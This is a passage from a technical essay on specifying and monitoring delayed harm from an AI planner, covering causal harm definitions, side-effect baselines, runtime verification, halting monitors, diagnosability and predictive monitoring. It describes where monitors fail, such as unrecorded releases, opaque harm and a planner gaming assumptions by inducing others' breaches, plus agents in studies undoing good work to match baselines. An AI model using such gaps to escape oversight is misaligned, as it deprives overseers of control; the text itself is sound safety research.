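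This works before the release, inside a model, but observation alone is not enough afterwards. The observer in Clarkson and Schneider's theory may reset the system at any time and start a new execution, and so collects several partial histories. Nobody can reset an aquifer, so even in year 23, with people ill, inspectors have only one of the two records that together refute "no earlier catastrophe". The other has to come from the world model, and if the model is wrong about the untouched aquifer, the verdict may be wrong too.

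Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the same point about medicine. Nobody can measure what happens to the same patient both with and without a treatment, so working out how often a treatment kills people who would otherwise have lived requires a causal model as well as data.

It may also be unclear which history is the baseline. Philosophers following David Lewis evaluate "if A had happened, B would have happened" by looking at the possible worlds most similar to the actual one in which A happens. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) extends this to infinite traces. One problem there is that two alternatives can each be closest without being comparable. Perhaps the planner could have chosen a different additive or a different site, and only one of those choices would have kept people safe. Then people *might* have been safe,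 because that requires safety in only one of the closest alternatives, but it is false that they *would* have been, because that requires safety in all of them.

There may also be no closest alternative. Suppose the planner orders a release every year forever, and we ask what would have happened if it had stopped for good at some time. Stopping in year 100 changes less than stopping in year 50, and stopping later always changes less still, so every alternative has a closer one. Finkbeiner and Siber handle such sequences by looking for a point beyond which all the closer alternatives have the same outcome.

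In a system whose behaviour is fully specified, a computer can work out causes of this kind. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) defines the cause of an effect on a given trace as the smallest property of the system's inputs such that cause and effect both hold on the trace and the effect disappears in the closest traces without the cause. The paper proves that if the effect is a guarantee property, so is the cause. "People are poisoned at some time" is a guarantee property, so a finite record of the inputs is enough to show that its cause was present. But identifying that property as the cause requires the whole system model, and the automaton that describes the cause can be exponentially large in the size of the system.

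### A definition of harm

So far a history either contains a c or doesn't. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a definition that also covers better and worse outcomes. They describe a situation by variables and equations that determine each variable from its causes. To ask what would have happened otherwise, one sets a variable to another value and recomputes everything downstream. They add an outcome variable, a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a *default utility* d, which represents what the person could normally expect. An event harms someone if

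- **H1:** the actual outcome has a utility below d, and
- **H2:** there is an alternative to the event such that the event, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

Under the simplest test for "caused", the *but-for* test, an event caused the worse outcome if the better one would have occurred had the alternative event happened instead. Beckers and colleagues use a more permissive test by Halpern, which lets one hold other variables fixed at their actual values while changing the event. A cause must also be minimal, with no irrelevant parts.

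The default separates harming from failing to help. If Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but he had no claim to the clubs, so H1 fails. Beckers and colleagues see it as a strength of their definition that people can disagree about the default. By their account, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in much of Europe. Likewise, a planner that leaves the old landfill alone harms the people nearby only if clean water is their default.

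Dalrymple and colleagues, including Halpern, present this definition in an appendix as an "appealing starting point" for safety specifications. They explain causation using the but-for test and note that the full definition is more complicated. They admit that covering the downstream effects of an event in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge". The simplification matters for delayed harm because a long latency gives other causes more time to produce the same harm.

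**Harm that would have come anyway.** Suppose the landfill would have poisoned people in year 40, but it never does because people stop drinking the water after the disaster in year 23. People are poisoned at some time with or without the release, so the release fails the but-for test. Under the full definition, we can hold fixed the fact that the landfill poisoned nobody. Without the release there is then no poisoning, so the release caused harm. Beckers and colleagues use the same reasoning for a Batman who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him.

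Another proposed remedy is to put dates on the variables. "Poisoned by year 23" is true with the release and false without it, so the but-for test works again. Replacing "no new catastrophe" with "no earlier catastrophe" has the same effect.

Suppose that a farm's pesticide would have poisoned the same people in year 23 even without the additive, and that the additive would have done so without the pesticide. Removing the release would not prevent the poisoning, even with the pesticide held fixed. Under the definition, only the two together are a cause, so the release alone does not count as harming anyone. It does not count as harmful under either baseline rule either. If one AI planner had ordered the additive and another the pesticide, a verifier could certify each planner against a baseline in which the other one acts, and the town would still be poisoned.

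The problem gets worse with more contributors. If 100 firms release one unit each and 60 units are enough to poison the town, a minimal cause consists of 41 releases, and no single firm makes a difference.

In another example, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely. Beckers and colleagues call this harm but not *strict* harm, which also requires that the alternative would not have been worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have avoided both the fence and the stationary car. If the model includes that option, the harm is strict. Similarly, if a planner's additive causes harm but prevents a worse disaster, whether the harm is strict may depend on whether someone thought to include a safer additive in the model.

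The table compares the three tests when the actual poisoning comes in year 23 and the default is that nobody is poisoned.

| What happens without the release | No new catastrophe | No earlier catastrophe | Does the release harm people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is ever poisoned | Violated | Violated | Yes |
| The landfill poisons them in year 40 | Satisfied | Violated | Yes |
| The pesticide poisons them in year 23 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Only together with the pesticide |
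| A cooling failure poisons more people in year 10 | Satisfied | Satisfied | Yes, but not strictly |

### Is doing nothing a good baseline?

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action instead of a default utility. They describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills. If the default is "no treatment", the first treatment harms nobody, and the second harms the 10% of patients whom it kills but who would have recovered untreated.

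In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) get 16% and 20% for the same treatments, because they compare each treatment with all the alternatives and take being cured as the default. They object that if "no treatment" is the default, a hospital that never treats anyone harms nobody. Richens and colleagues can reply that the default may be something else, such as standard clinical practice, but Beckers and colleagues point out that a doctor who follows standard practice and triggers a rare allergic reaction then harms nobody, since the action and the default are the same. I think the objection to using inaction as the default is the more serious one for AI systems that already run something. If the planner operates a water treatment plant, "doing nothing" might poison the town within a week, and almost any action would look harmless by comparison. *Challenges for Using Impact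 Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) also warns that inaction baselines do not always represent safe policies.

Researchers have tried several baselines in small simulated worlds, where they penalise an AI agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found that the choice of baseline creates incentives of its own:

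- With the *starting state* as the baseline, the agent interferes with changes it didn't cause. In one test it took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it.
- With a history in which the agent *never acts* as the baseline, it may undo its own good work. It earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back so that the world would match the baseline, where the vase breaks.
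- With a *stepwise* baseline, in which the agent skips only its latest action, both incentives disappear, but so may delayed harm.

The stepwise baseline misses the coolant poisoning. In year 0, the worlds with and without the release differ only by some additive in the ground. By year 23 the release is long past, so the baseline for that year also contains the poisoning. Krakovna and colleagues therefore roll both worlds forward from the moment of the action, with the agent inactive, and compare the results. An earlier method compared them at a single later step and missed anything that happened after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare all later steps but give distant ones less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a permanent difference that begins in year 23 has about 9% of the weight of one that begins immediately. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that a rollout of fixed length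 still misses impacts that come after it ends.

Sometimes the planner should undo its own effects. Ordering a cleanup in year 3, while a cleanup still works, is the best thing it can do. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all such offsetting, including offsetting that prevents delayed side effects.

### Three ways to write the requirement

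One option is to keep G¬c, which forbids the harm from every source. This needs no baseline, and a single record can refute it. But if the world model contains even one outside source that the planner can't control, the verifier has to reject every plan, including doing nothing. A planner that treats G¬c as a goal also has a reason to take control of the landfill and the farms, much like the agent with the sushi.

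Another option is to bound the risk that the planner *adds*, but two ways of measuring this can give different answers. One is the change in the death rate. The treatment that kills 20% of patients lowers the death rate by 30 percentage points compared with no treatment, so its added risk is negative by this measure. The other is the share of patients harmed. The treatment harms 10% of patients, who die but would have survived without it. In the terms of Richens and colleagues, the gain of 30 points is a benefit of 40 minus a harm of 10. A clinical trial can measure the gain but not the harm, which depends on what would have happened to the same patient without treatment. A regulator who wants to apply "first, do no harm" has to measure the harm, and so needs matched pairs and a causal model.

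AI developers have used baselines of this sort. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Anthropic's 2023 AI Safety Levels, one of which covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with non-AI baselines such as search engines or textbooks. Restricting the baseline to non-AI tools is sensible because otherwise two developers could each cite the other's system as the baseline, like the planners with the additive and the pesticide.

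The remaining option is to require good conduct only under stated assumptions about others. Let o mean that someone other than the planner breaks one of the assumptions, for example that the landfill's operator keeps it sealed. The obvious formula is G¬o → G¬c, "if nobody else ever breaks the assumptions, there is never a mass poisoning". Unfortunately this is a liveness property. After a poisoning in year 23, someone could still break an assumption in year 500, and the trace would satisfy the formula. The fix is the same as for the baselines:

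(¬c U o) ∨ G¬c

or "no mass poisoning before someone else breaks an assumption". This is an ordinary safety property of one history. If nobody else has broken an assumption by year 23, the actual record up to that year refutes it, and inspectors don't need to know what would have happened otherwise.

I find this the most practical of the three, although it replaces the question of what caused the poisoning with the question of who broke a rule first. A trivial breach in year 2 would excuse the planner for everything afterwards, so the assumptions should cover only breaches that could themselves lead to a mass poisoning. The planner must also be unable to cause a breach, or it could comply by persuading the landfill's operator to break the seal. The list of assumptions has to be complete, because the proof fails if the world model contains a source of poisoning that none of them covers, though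 the engineers then learn about the gap before the release.

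## When can an observer tell that the property has been violated, and is it still possible to act?

After the planner releases the additive, inspectors have a record that grows by one state a year. They want to know whether the record so far is enough to determine if the requirement is met or violated. *Runtime verification* is the study of this problem. A *monitor*, usually a program that engineers generate from a formula, reads each state as it arrives and then gives a verdict.

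### Three verdicts

The usual scheme for such monitors, which Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart introduced under the name LTL₃, has three verdicts:

- **true** if the record is a good prefix,
- **false** if it is a bad prefix,
- **unknown** in all other cases.

Later states never overturn a "true" or "false" verdict, because no continuation can undo a good or bad prefix. As Amjad and colleagues explain, "unknown" only marks the absence of a truth value for the record and isn't a third truth value.

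G¬c has no good prefix, so its monitor never outputs "true". On the coolant trace it outputs "unknown" until the poisoning in year 23 and "false" from then on. The discovery of the breakdown product in year 9 does not change the output. The monitor can reach a verdict earlier only if it also uses a world model to rule out some continuations of the trace.

Two decades of "unknown" verdicts are not much use to an inspector. The RV-LTL variant of the scheme replaces them with *presumptive* verdicts, which are the verdicts that would be correct if the trace ended now. For G¬c the verdict is "presumably true" in every year up to year 22, which means only that nobody has been poisoned yet. For requirements that nest "always" and "eventually", the verdict can be close to arbitrary. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that alternates between on and off forever. The requirement that it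 be on infinitely often is presumably true if the observer stops watching while the light is on, and presumably false one step later.

Bauer, Küster and Vegliach (2013), in *From propositional to first-order monitoring*, hold that a proper monitor never reverses a verdict and that its work per state doesn't grow with the length of the record. Presumptive verdicts can be reversed, so a monitor that gives them doesn't qualify. LTL₃ verdicts are never reversed, but the monitor still has to compute them.

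### Rewriting the formula year by year

One method is *formula progression*. After each state, the monitor replaces the formula with whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy:

- G p becomes (p now) ∧ G p.
- F p becomes (p now) ∨ F p.
- p U q becomes (q now) ∨ ((p now) ∧ (p U q)).

In year 0 there is no poisoning, so G¬c becomes "true ∧ G¬c", which simplifies to G¬c. The same happens in each of the next 22 years, so the monitor starts year 23 with its original formula and doesn't need to store a record of the earlier years. When c occurs in year 23, the formula becomes "false ∧ G¬c", which simplifies to false.

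By contrast, G(c → F r), which requires engineers to eventually restore the supply after every poisoning, never simplifies to true or false. After the poisoning in year 23, it becomes F r ∧ G(c → F r). Inspectors can see from the extra F r that a repair is outstanding. When engineers restore the supply, the extra F r disappears and the original formula remains.

Simplification is the difficult step. The formula (X a) ∨ (X ¬a), where X means "in the next state", holds on every trace because the next state either contains a or doesn't. A simplifier that works on one state at a time won't detect this at the start. The formula becomes a ∨ ¬a, which is always true, only after the monitor has read one state. Amjad and colleagues proved that progression gives exactly the LTL₃ verdicts if the monitor can identify every formula that is always true or always false. Earlier work had asserted this without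 proof. The formula can also grow exponentially as the monitor rewrites it, although people who simplify after each step report that it usually stays manageable.

In general, recognising a bad prefix is hard. Bauer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given record is a bad prefix for a given temporal-logic formula is *PSPACE-complete*. This means that a computer can do it with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the input, but that the problem is as hard as any other problem with this feature, and nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Their proof is short. Let u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on be formulas that describe the recorded states one by one. The record is a bad prefix for φ exactly when no trace at all satisfies

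u₀ ∧ X u₁ ∧ XX u₂ ∧ … ∧ φ

so a program that tests whether formulas are satisfiable can also recognise bad prefixes, and that test needs only polynomial memory. In the other direction, φ is satisfiable exactly when a record of one state is *not* a bad prefix for Xφ. Recognising bad prefixes is therefore at least as hard as testing satisfiability, which was already known to be PSPACE-complete.

None of this matters for G¬c, because the monitor only has to look for a c. Complicated formulas require more computation, but engineers can often do it in advance by turning the formula into an automaton that then does a fixed amount of work per state.

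But they can't avoid it by running one simple monitor per clause. Together, the clauses G(c → G¬r), "after a poisoning nobody ever restores the supply", and G(c → F r) are equivalent to G¬c. In year 23, the year of the poisoning, a monitor for the whole specification therefore reports "false", but a monitor for either clause alone reports "unknown", because restoration may or may not come. An office that ran only the two clause monitors would see no violation until someone restored the supply. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart had pointed out that one can't compute the verdict on a compound formula from the verdicts on its parts. Amjad and colleagues got around this by keeping the full sets of good and bad prefixes for each part.

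### Ugly prefixes

A prefix is *ugly* if no finite extension of it is good or bad. After an ugly prefix, the monitor will output "unknown" forever, so the inspectors gain nothing by continuing to run it.

The coolant record up to year 8 is undecided but not ugly for ¬c U w, "no mass poisoning until the breakdown product is measurable". A w in the next year makes the record good, and a poisoning without a w makes it bad. For G(c → F r), every record is ugly, including the empty one. A record can also *become* ugly. Suppose a contract requires that either the breakdown product is measurable in year 1, or engineers restore the supply infinitely often. A w in year 1 satisfies the contract. Without it, the contract is met only if there are infinitely many restorations, which no finite record can confirm or rule out.

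| Requirement | Verdict on the coolant trace | Possible verdicts on other traces |
|---|---|---|
| No mass poisoning from year 0 through year 30 | False in year 23 | Always true or false by year 30 |
| G¬c | False in year 23 | False, or unknown for ever |
| ¬c U w | True in year 9 | True, false, or unknown for ever |
| w in year 1, or infinitely many restorations | Unknown for ever, and ugly from year 1 | True in year 1, or unknown for ever |
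| G(c → F r) | Unknown for ever, and ugly from the start | Unknown for ever |

Researchers disagree about which of these requirements should be called *monitorable*. Under a weak definition, often credited to Pnueli and Zaks, a property needs only one good or bad prefix, which excludes just the last row. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart require that a property have no ugly prefixes, which also excludes the odd contract. Under a strong definition, every trace must yield a verdict. Of the five requirements, only the one with the 30-year limit qualifies, because a property is strongly monitorable exactly when it is both a safety property and a guarantee property.

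Every safety property is monitorable in the sense of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, and so is every guarantee property and every combination of the two by "and", "or" and "not". Their definition requires only that a verdict always remain possible. For G¬c, such as "no mass poisoning ever", the only possible verdict is "false", so the property is monitorable because a mass poisoning could always still happen.

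### What a monitor that can only halt is able to enforce

A verdict protects people only if someone can act on it. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, distinguishes three uses of a monitor. In runtime *verification*, the monitor only observes and reports. In runtime *adaptation*, it responds after a violation to limit the damage or prevent a repetition. In runtime *enforcement*, it sits between the system and the world and stops a violation before it happens. In the coolant example, an alarm in year 23 is verification, trucking in bottled water is adaptation, and enforcement would have prevented anyone from falling ill.

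Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what enforcement can achieve if the monitor's only power is to halt the system. Firewalls and most protection mechanisms in operating systems are of this kind. His argument has three steps:

1. The monitor sees one execution, so the requirement must judge each execution by itself. This excludes comparisons with a baseline history, such as "no earlier catastrophe".
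2. The monitor can't see the future. If the record as it stands is unacceptable, the monitor has to step in, even if some continuation would put things right, because the system might stop before it gets that far.
3. If the monitor rejects an execution, it has to do so after finitely many steps.

A requirement that meets all three conditions is a safety property. F r is not a safety property, so halting can't enforce it. For example, if nobody has restored the water supply yet, a monitor can't restore it by shutting everything down.

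Schneider also considered the rule that no user is denied a resource for ever. It isn't a safety property, because access could still come after any finite wait. Adding a maximum waiting time makes it one, since a record in which someone has waited too long is a bad prefix. But Schneider noted that some safety properties can't be enforced by halting, and rules with deadlines are a good example.

### Clocks and aquifers don't stop

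Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), divided events into those that a monitor can prevent, which they call *controllable*, and those that it can only observe. Their standard example of an event that is only observable is the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- After every request, the system must deliver within three time units, unless it stops in the meantime.

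Both are safety properties. The login rule is enforceable because the monitor can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed, even though it can't prevent the failure. The delivery rule is not enforceable. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, nobody has broken the rule yet, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene. If the next event is a fourth tick, it breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent the tick.

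To capture the difference, Basin and colleagues strengthened the definition of safety. Every violating trace must have a bad prefix whose last event the monitor could have refused, not only observed. They also require a program that can decide at each step whether to intervene. If a finite automaton describes the rule, a computer can check whether the rule is enforceable and, if so, construct the monitor, though the check is again PSPACE-complete.

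In the coolant example, the monitor can block the planner's order to release the additive, but not the appearance of the breakdown product, the poisoning or the passage of time. Since the shortest bad prefix for G¬c ends with the poisoning, G¬c is a safety property that a monitor can check but not enforce. In Schneider's setting, halting the target ends the execution, so nothing can go wrong afterward. Here the target is an AI planner together with an aquifer, and only the planner can be halted. Halting it in year 23 does not remove the additive, which has already been in the ground for 23 years.

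The same goes for the rule that engineers must restore the supply within ten years of every poisoning. If they haven't done so by the end of year 33, they have broken the rule, and a monitor that can halt the planner can't undo the violation.

Halting can even make matters worse. A cleanup still works until year 5, but if the planner is the one that would order it, switching the planner off in year 3 prevents the cleanup. Some enforcement monitors can also suppress single actions or insert new ones. Such a monitor could order the cleanup itself, but it would need a reason to do so in the first five years, when the verdict on G¬c is still "unknown".

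A halting monitor can enforce G¬a, "the planner never orders a release", because every shortest bad prefix of this rule ends with the order, which the monitor can refuse. However, it also refuses harmless releases. In the literature on enforcement, a monitor should be *sound*, meaning that it prevents every violation, and *transparent*, meaning that it leaves every acceptable execution alone. If the additive is the only possible source of poison, blocking all releases enforces G¬c soundly. It isn't transparent, because a release that never poisons anyone is compatible with G¬c. To block only the dangerous releases, the monitor would have to identify them in year 0, and nothing in the record up to then distinguishes them from harmless ones.

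### Releases that nobody recorded

All of this assumes that the inspectors can read every letter of every state, and often they can't. For example, the planner's order may have gone through a contractor who kept no books, so the a in year 0 is in the trace but not in anyone's record.

Engineers who study faults in machines have a concept for this. A system is *diagnosable* if, whenever a fault occurs, the observer eventually knows that it did. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, writes this as

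G(e → F K P e)

where e is a fault that the observer can't see, P means "now or at some earlier time", and K means "the observer knows that". To know something, in this sense, is for it to be true on every trace that the system could have produced and that looks the same so far. The definition thus depends on a description of what the system can do, which is already a modest world model.

Bollig illustrates the definition with four systems. Each can run forever without a fault, in which case the observer sees only normal readings. The systems differ in what happens when a fault occurs.

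| System | What the observer sees if there is a fault | When the observer knows |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | A normal reading at the fault, one more normal reading, then alarms for ever | Two steps after the fault |
| S₂ | Normal readings for ever | Never |
| S₃ | A blank at the moment of the fault, then normal readings for ever | Immediately |
| S₄ | A normal reading at the fault, any finite number of further normal readings, then alarms for ever | Eventually, with no limit on the delay |

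S₄ is the interesting case for delayed harm. Every fault in it is eventually detected, so it is diagnosable by the definition above. But for any number D, it has a trace on which the fault is still hidden after D steps, so there is no upper limit on how long detection can take. Bollig notes that the classical literature on diagnosis uses a stricter definition, which requires every fault to be detected within the same number of steps D.

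The two notions coincide for many systems. Suppose that a system has finitely many internal states and that every infinite run through those states is a possible trace. If a fault could stay hidden long enough, the faulty run and the fault-free run that looks just like it would return to a pair of states they had already been in. They could then repeat that loop forever, and the fault would never be detected. So if every fault is eventually detected, all faults are detected within some fixed time. S₄ is an exception only because its description rules out the trace on which the alarm never comes. That is a liveness assumption, which no record could show to be wrong.

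Checking diagnosability with a given delay D is easier than recognising bad prefixes. A system fails exactly when it has two traces, one with a fault at some point and one that has had no fault, that look the same up to D steps after that point. A program can search for such a pair by running two copies of the system side by side, and Bollig gives the running time as polynomial in the size of the system and in D.

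### Nine years to find out, five years to act

Now suppose that every release makes the breakdown product measurable after exactly nine years, and that nothing else does. An unrecorded release is then diagnosable with a delay of nine years, much like the fault in S₁. In year 9 the inspectors find the product, so they know that someone released the additive in year 0. If the rule was G¬a, they can report a violation 14 years before anyone falls ill.

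Cleanup stopped working after year 5, so diagnosability alone is not enough. The inspectors also need the detection delay to be no longer than the period in which cleanup works.

Bollig proves that a single observer can discover faults within D steps if and only if it can rule them out after D steps. If the water is clean in year 20, the inspectors can certify that nobody released the additive in year 11 or earlier, but they cannot tell whether anyone released it in years 12 to 20. In year 20, people can still clean up only releases from year 15 or later, so the inspectors cannot detect a release until it is too late to clean it up.

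The assumptions were also favorable. If the old landfill leaks the same breakdown product, a positive sample no longer proves a release, and the situation is closer to S₂. If the product moves through some soils much more slowly than others, and nobody can say how long it might take at most, the situation is closer to S₄.

When there are several observers, at least one may be sure to discover any fault, even though none can rule out faults alone. In an example adapted from Bollig, two laboratories each test half of the wells, and the product from any release shows up in only one half. If there is a release, one of the laboratories finds out. But if there is none, neither can certify this without sharing results, because the other might have found something.

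S₃ shows that a gap in the record can be as informative as an alarm. If the planner's log has an entry for every year except year 0, the gap is suspicious, but it is proof only if entries never go missing for innocent reasons, and in practice they do. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) studies monitors whose observations may be lost, corrupted or reordered before they arrive. Its examples include messages from a Mars rover that arrive out of order, and drones whose monitors need adjusting by hand because dropped data causes false readings. One question in this field is which requirements are immune to which kinds of noise. G¬c is immune to reordering, because a record that contains a poisoning violates it wherever the poisoning appears. "No poisoning before restoration" is not, because swapping two entries can turn a violation into compliance.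 Neither is immune to the loss of the only entry that mentions the poisoning.

### Poisonings that nobody noticed

The harm itself may also go undetected, in which case the inspectors cannot refute G¬c. The additive might cause a slow rise in kidney disease, rather than a sudden mass poisoning, and doctors might attribute it to diet. The trace still has a bad prefix for G¬c. But if a town with clean water and a poor diet could have produced the same medical records, the inspectors' verdict remains "unknown" even after year 23.

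If the health authority publishes statistics that would reveal the poisoning six years later, the poisoning is diagnosable with a delay of six years, and the observer reaches a verdict in year 29. If no statistics would ever reveal it, computer scientists call the poisoning *opaque*. Opacity is the opposite of diagnosability and means that the observer never knows a secret event has taken place. Security engineers usually want opacity, and so would an operator trying to hide the releases.

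If the contractor has to log every release on the day it happens, the delay in discovering it falls from nine years to zero, and the inspectors have five years in which a cleanup works. They would still need grounds for ordering one, and water samples taken during those five years would look the same as if the additive were harmless.

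## Can a world model show that harm is coming before it happens?

Knowledge of the chemistry could give inspectors a reason to order a cleanup while one would still work, which water samples don't. If chemists know that the additive turns into a poison that reaches the wells 23 years later, they can rule out most of the harmless futures that a monitor for G¬c ("mass poisoning never happens") would otherwise have to treat as possible. A monitor that excludes these futures can reach a verdict much sooner.

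### Bad prefixes relative to a model

An ordinary bad prefix for a property P is a record that no continuation at all can bring back into P. Let M be the set of traces that a world model allows, and let α be a record with which at least one of those traces begins. Then α is a *model-relative bad prefix* for P if

∀β: αβ ∈ M ⇒ αβ ∉ P

This means that every continuation the model allows violates P. If every continuation the model allows satisfies P, then α is a *model-relative good prefix*. Henzinger and Saraç (2020), in *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, call M an assumption and say that a record "negatively" or "positively" determines a property under it. When M contains all traces, both definitions reduce to the ordinary ones.

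For the coolant, the record needs a fifth letter, k, for a year in which workers clean up the site. A very simple world model has three rules:

- If workers clean up in the year of a release or in one of the next five years, the release has no further effects.
- If they don't, the breakdown product is measurable from the ninth year after the release, and a mass poisoning follows in the 23rd.
- Nothing else causes a mass poisoning or produces the breakdown product.

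If the record through year 5 shows a release in year 0 and no cleanup, every trace in M that begins this way contains a poisoning in year 23. These six states are therefore a model-relative bad prefix for G¬c. The record through year 4 is not a bad prefix, because workers could still clean up in year 5. The model allows a verdict in year 5, when there is still nothing to measure in the groundwater. Without the model, the verdict would come 18 years later, at the poisoning.

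If nobody recorded the release, the verdict comes in year 9, when the breakdown product shows that the release happened and that nobody cleaned it up.

### Monitors that predict

The idea comes from software. Leucker, in *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, asked why a monitor should consider every continuation of a record when the program it watches can produce only some of them. But if the monitor considers only the runs the program can produce, its first verdict requires *model checking*, an exhaustive analysis of the complete system that often takes a great deal of computation. This is because the record is empty before the program's first step, and the verdict on an empty record is "true" exactly when every run of the program satisfies the requirement.

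Leucker's solution was to use an *over-approximation*, a simplified program that can produce every run of the real one and possibly others. If the over-approximation is the program itself, the monitor has to do full model checking. If it allows every run, the monitor is an ordinary one with three verdicts. Engineers can choose any over-approximation between these extremes.

Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally like to have a formal proof before an AI system acts. Producing that proof is a form of model checking, because it amounts to a "true" verdict on the empty record, relative to a world model in which the AI system is running. An alarm in year 5 is a "false" verdict on a longer record, relative to the same kind of model. A team that has built a world model for a certificate could therefore later use it to monitor the aquifer.

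Sometimes the record doesn't fit the model. Then it is true both that every allowed continuation violates P and that every allowed continuation satisfies P, because there are no allowed continuations. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) therefore adds a fourth monitor verdict, "out of model".

They illustrate it with the requirement that an event never happens and the assumption that it happens at most once. Suppose the world model allows at most one mass poisoning, and the monitor reports "false" in year 23. The inspectors can then *reset* the monitor, which means asking the same question about only the years from now on, while the monitor keeps all its information about the past. The new verdict is "true", because the one poisoning the model allows has already happened. If there is a second poisoning in year 40,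 the monitor reports "out of model".

Writing the model into the requirement would let an ordinary monitor give early warnings. A record that fits M is a bad prefix for P relative to M exactly when it is an ordinary bad prefix for P ∩ M. But a monitor for P ∩ M also reports "false" when the record merely contradicts the model, so inspectors might blame the planner for an error in the chemists' model.

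A model saves more time when it rules out more possible futures. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of ten events in a row, each 50 to 100 time units after the previous one. The monitor checked whether the tenth event came within 675 units of the first. It reached a verdict before the tenth event in 33 of 1,000 runs without the timing model and in 522 with it.

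They also simulated a conveyor belt with a fault that no sensor reports. A healthy station takes 8 to 10 time units and a faulty one 7 to 9, so a station that stops after 7.5 units must be faulty, but one that stops after 8.5 could be healthy or faulty. The monitor recorded the time of each event only to within two units. It could still detect the fault by combining observations, because a series of them may be impossible for a healthy belt even if each is possible on its own. In 93 of 1,000 runs it needed only two observations, but the slowest run took 77. Inspectors would be in a similar position if the additive moved faster through some soils than through others.

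Larger models make monitoring slower. In a scheduling example from the same paper, the longest wait for a verdict rose from 0.1 milliseconds for a model with 14 locations to 1.3 seconds for one with 14,336. A delay of 1.3 seconds would hardly matter to an inspector who gets one reading a year, but a world model that includes the town's people would be much larger.

Measured quantities such as concentrations add a difficulty that faster computers can't remove. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, consider the requirement that a number x rises at every step and at some point equals exactly 2. If x jumps from 0 to 3, the requirement can no longer be met, because x would have to fall to reach 2. A person can see this easily, but no algorithm can recognise every record that rules out meeting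 a requirement with arithmetic of this kind.

### Inevitable harm and harm that the planner can't rule out

The verdict in year 5 comes just after the last chance to clean up. By definition, every continuation that the model allows after a model-relative bad prefix includes a poisoning, even if everyone tries to prevent it. A monitor that waits for such a prefix can report the violation before the poisoning happens, but if the model is right, it is then too late to prevent the poisoning.

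Before year 5, inspectors need to know whether the planner can still prevent the poisoning. Computer scientists describe this kind of problem as a *safety game*. One player is the planner, which chooses each year whether to release the additive, order a cleanup or do nothing. The other player stands for the surroundings, and its moves are everything else that the model allows, such as different kinds of weather. The planner loses if a mass poisoning ever happens. The *losing region* is the set of positions from which the surroundings can bring about a poisoning whatever the planner does. If there are finitely many positions, a program can find the losing region by working backwards:

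1. Start with the positions in which a poisoning is happening.
2. Add every position in which each of the planner's moves leaves the surroundings at least one reply that leads into the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

From any position outside the final set, the planner has a move after which no reply leads into the set. If it always chooses such a move, poisoning never happens. It may have very few safe moves to choose from. In the simple model, after four years without a cleanup, the planner's only safe move is to order one now.

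In the simple model, the planner enters the losing region when the poisoning becomes inevitable. The two no longer coincide if chance affects the outcome. Suppose a cleanup is certain to work through year 2, but in years 3 to 5 it works only if the winter is dry.

| No cleanup through | Verdict on G¬c | Can the planner still guarantee that nobody is poisoned? |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Unknown | Yes, by ordering a cleanup in year 2 |
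| Year 2 | Unknown | No, because the next three winters might all be wet |
| Year 4 | Unknown | No, but a cleanup in a dry year 5 would work |
| Year 5 | False | No |

By the end of year 2 the planner is in the losing region, although a dry winter could still save the town. To guarantee the town's safety, inspectors have to act three years before the monitor reports "false".

The losing region also depends on who the player is. A monitor that can only halt the planner depends on other people for any cleanup, and those people are part of its environment. A release therefore puts the monitor in the losing region, so it has to refuse every release.

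Another problem is that people react to early warnings. In the simple model, harm to the town is inevitable after year 5, but with 18 years' notice people would probably find other water. If the model leaves this out, its alarm may prove wrong because people acted on it. If the model includes other sources of water, the record through year 5 is not a bad prefix and the verdict stays "unknown". The losing region is then more useful than the verdict because, with the town's authorities as the player, it gives the last date on which they can still act. If a new waterworks takes four years to build, they have to begin by year 19.

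### When a model can rule the harm out

G¬c has no good prefix without a model. With a model, a record that contains no poisoning is a good prefix for G¬c exactly when no poisoning is reachable from the point where the record ends. In Bollig's example, a system produces normal readings for a while, then either a single harmless signal or a single error, and then normal readings for ever. An observer who sees the harmless signal knows that no error will ever occur.

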